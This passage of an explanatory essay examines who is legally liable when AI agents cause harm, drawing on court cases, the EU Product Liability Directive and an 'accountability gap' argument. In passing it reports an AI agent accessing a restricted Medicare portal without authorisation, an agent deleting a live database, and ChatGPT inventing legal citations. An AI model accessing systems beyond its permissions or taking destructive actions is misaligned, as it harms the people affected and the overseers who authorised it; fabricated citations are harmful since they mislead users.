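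An integrator can be liable for careless design, and sometimes for work that its customer delegates to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court in 2024 let a discrimination claim proceed against a company whose software screened job applicants. The judge accepted that the company could legally be the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

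The patient would probably find it harder to claim against the model's developer. A general model that misreads one faint scan isn't obviously defective, especially if the developer warned against unsupervised medical use. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims somewhat easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, covers the makers of defective components, and lets a court presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, so the benefit claimants who missed their rent would need another remedy.

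Professionals remain responsible for what they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Companies can also lose fees they earn under contracts. The AI Incident Database records that Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a A$439,000 report with fabricated references, after acknowledging that it had used generative AI.

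A supervisor's mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the people who designed the system. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road while using Tesla's driver-assistance system, and 33% to Tesla. The case wasn't about a language model, but a pharmacist with thirty seconds for each approval could similarly argue that the hospital and the integrator share the fault. Medsker and Virmani are right to worry that calling a system autonomous hides the workers who correct its errors while leaving them exposed to blame.

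A contract can change how much of the loss each party finally bears. Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault for the patient's £200,000 loss on the hospital and 40% on the integrator. In many legal systems, the patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which can then claim £80,000 from the integrator. If their contract caps the integrator's liability to the hospital at £20,000, the hospital is left paying £180,000, which is 90% of the loss.

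### Is there an accountability gap?

Medsker and Virmani argue that agents create an "accountability vacuum", because their power to act has outgrown the means of assigning responsibility and repairing harm. They give three causes. Many people contribute to an agent's behaviour, so nobody controls the whole chain of events. Agents act too fast for people to intervene. And legislators wrote the law for human decisions made one after another.

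However, courts have long dealt with complicated machines and with groups of companies that blame one another. They ask whether a person or company was careless, sold something defective or authorised the act. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. Medsker and Virmani themselves identify decisions that a court can examine. They observe that when an agent deletes a live database, one person has set its permissions and another has authorised its deployment.

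The decided cases therefore count against the strongest version of the claim, that nobody is responsible, but they suggest that responsibility may be hard to prove. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer had known. That test works less well for an agent whose actions none of its builders could have predicted than for a program that follows fixed rules.

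Proof is even harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the hospital's drafting agent sends an order to a pharmacy chain's agent, and the patient receives the wrong dose. The logs are incomplete, and the two agents are equally likely to have made the error. In a civil claim, the patient normally has to prove that a defendant is more likely than not to be responsible, so at exactly 50% the patient could lose against both organisations, even though one of their agents caused the injury.

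Courts sometimes relax that rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, so the precedent may not help a patient when only one organisation was careless and the patient can't show which. Reid and colleagues have this kind of failure in mind when they write that no single organisation's controls can reach some failures between agents.

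Existing law can also work too slowly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used ordinary software without agents, averaged people's annual income across fortnights and wrongly demanded money from many welfare recipients. The scheme began in the mid-2010s, but the Federal Court did not approve a settlement until 2021. The government eventually paid A$112 million in compensation under that settlement, too late to help families that needed the money in 2017.

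Criminal law has the clearest gap. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An agent isn't a legal person, and OpenAI says its staff didn't intend the access to the Medicare portal. Albanese sought advice in September on whether anyone had committed an offence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government is now considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under Australia's existing offence of this kind for foreign bribery, a company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A version for agents would focus the trial on the company's precautions, such as whether it restricted internet access and monitored the run.

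On balance, a victim can usually find someone to sue under negligence, product or agency law when one organisation controls the agents and the victim knows about the harm. Medsker and Virmani's argument is much stronger when either condition fails. The second condition failed in the Medicare incident, where Services Australia had nothing to investigate until OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI's responsibility was then easy to establish.

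Organisations that connect their agents can close part of the gap themselves. Before the hospital's agent sends its first order, the hospital and the pharmacy chain could agree to keep matching logs, to warn each other of problems within hours, and to compensate an injured patient before they decide how to split the cost.
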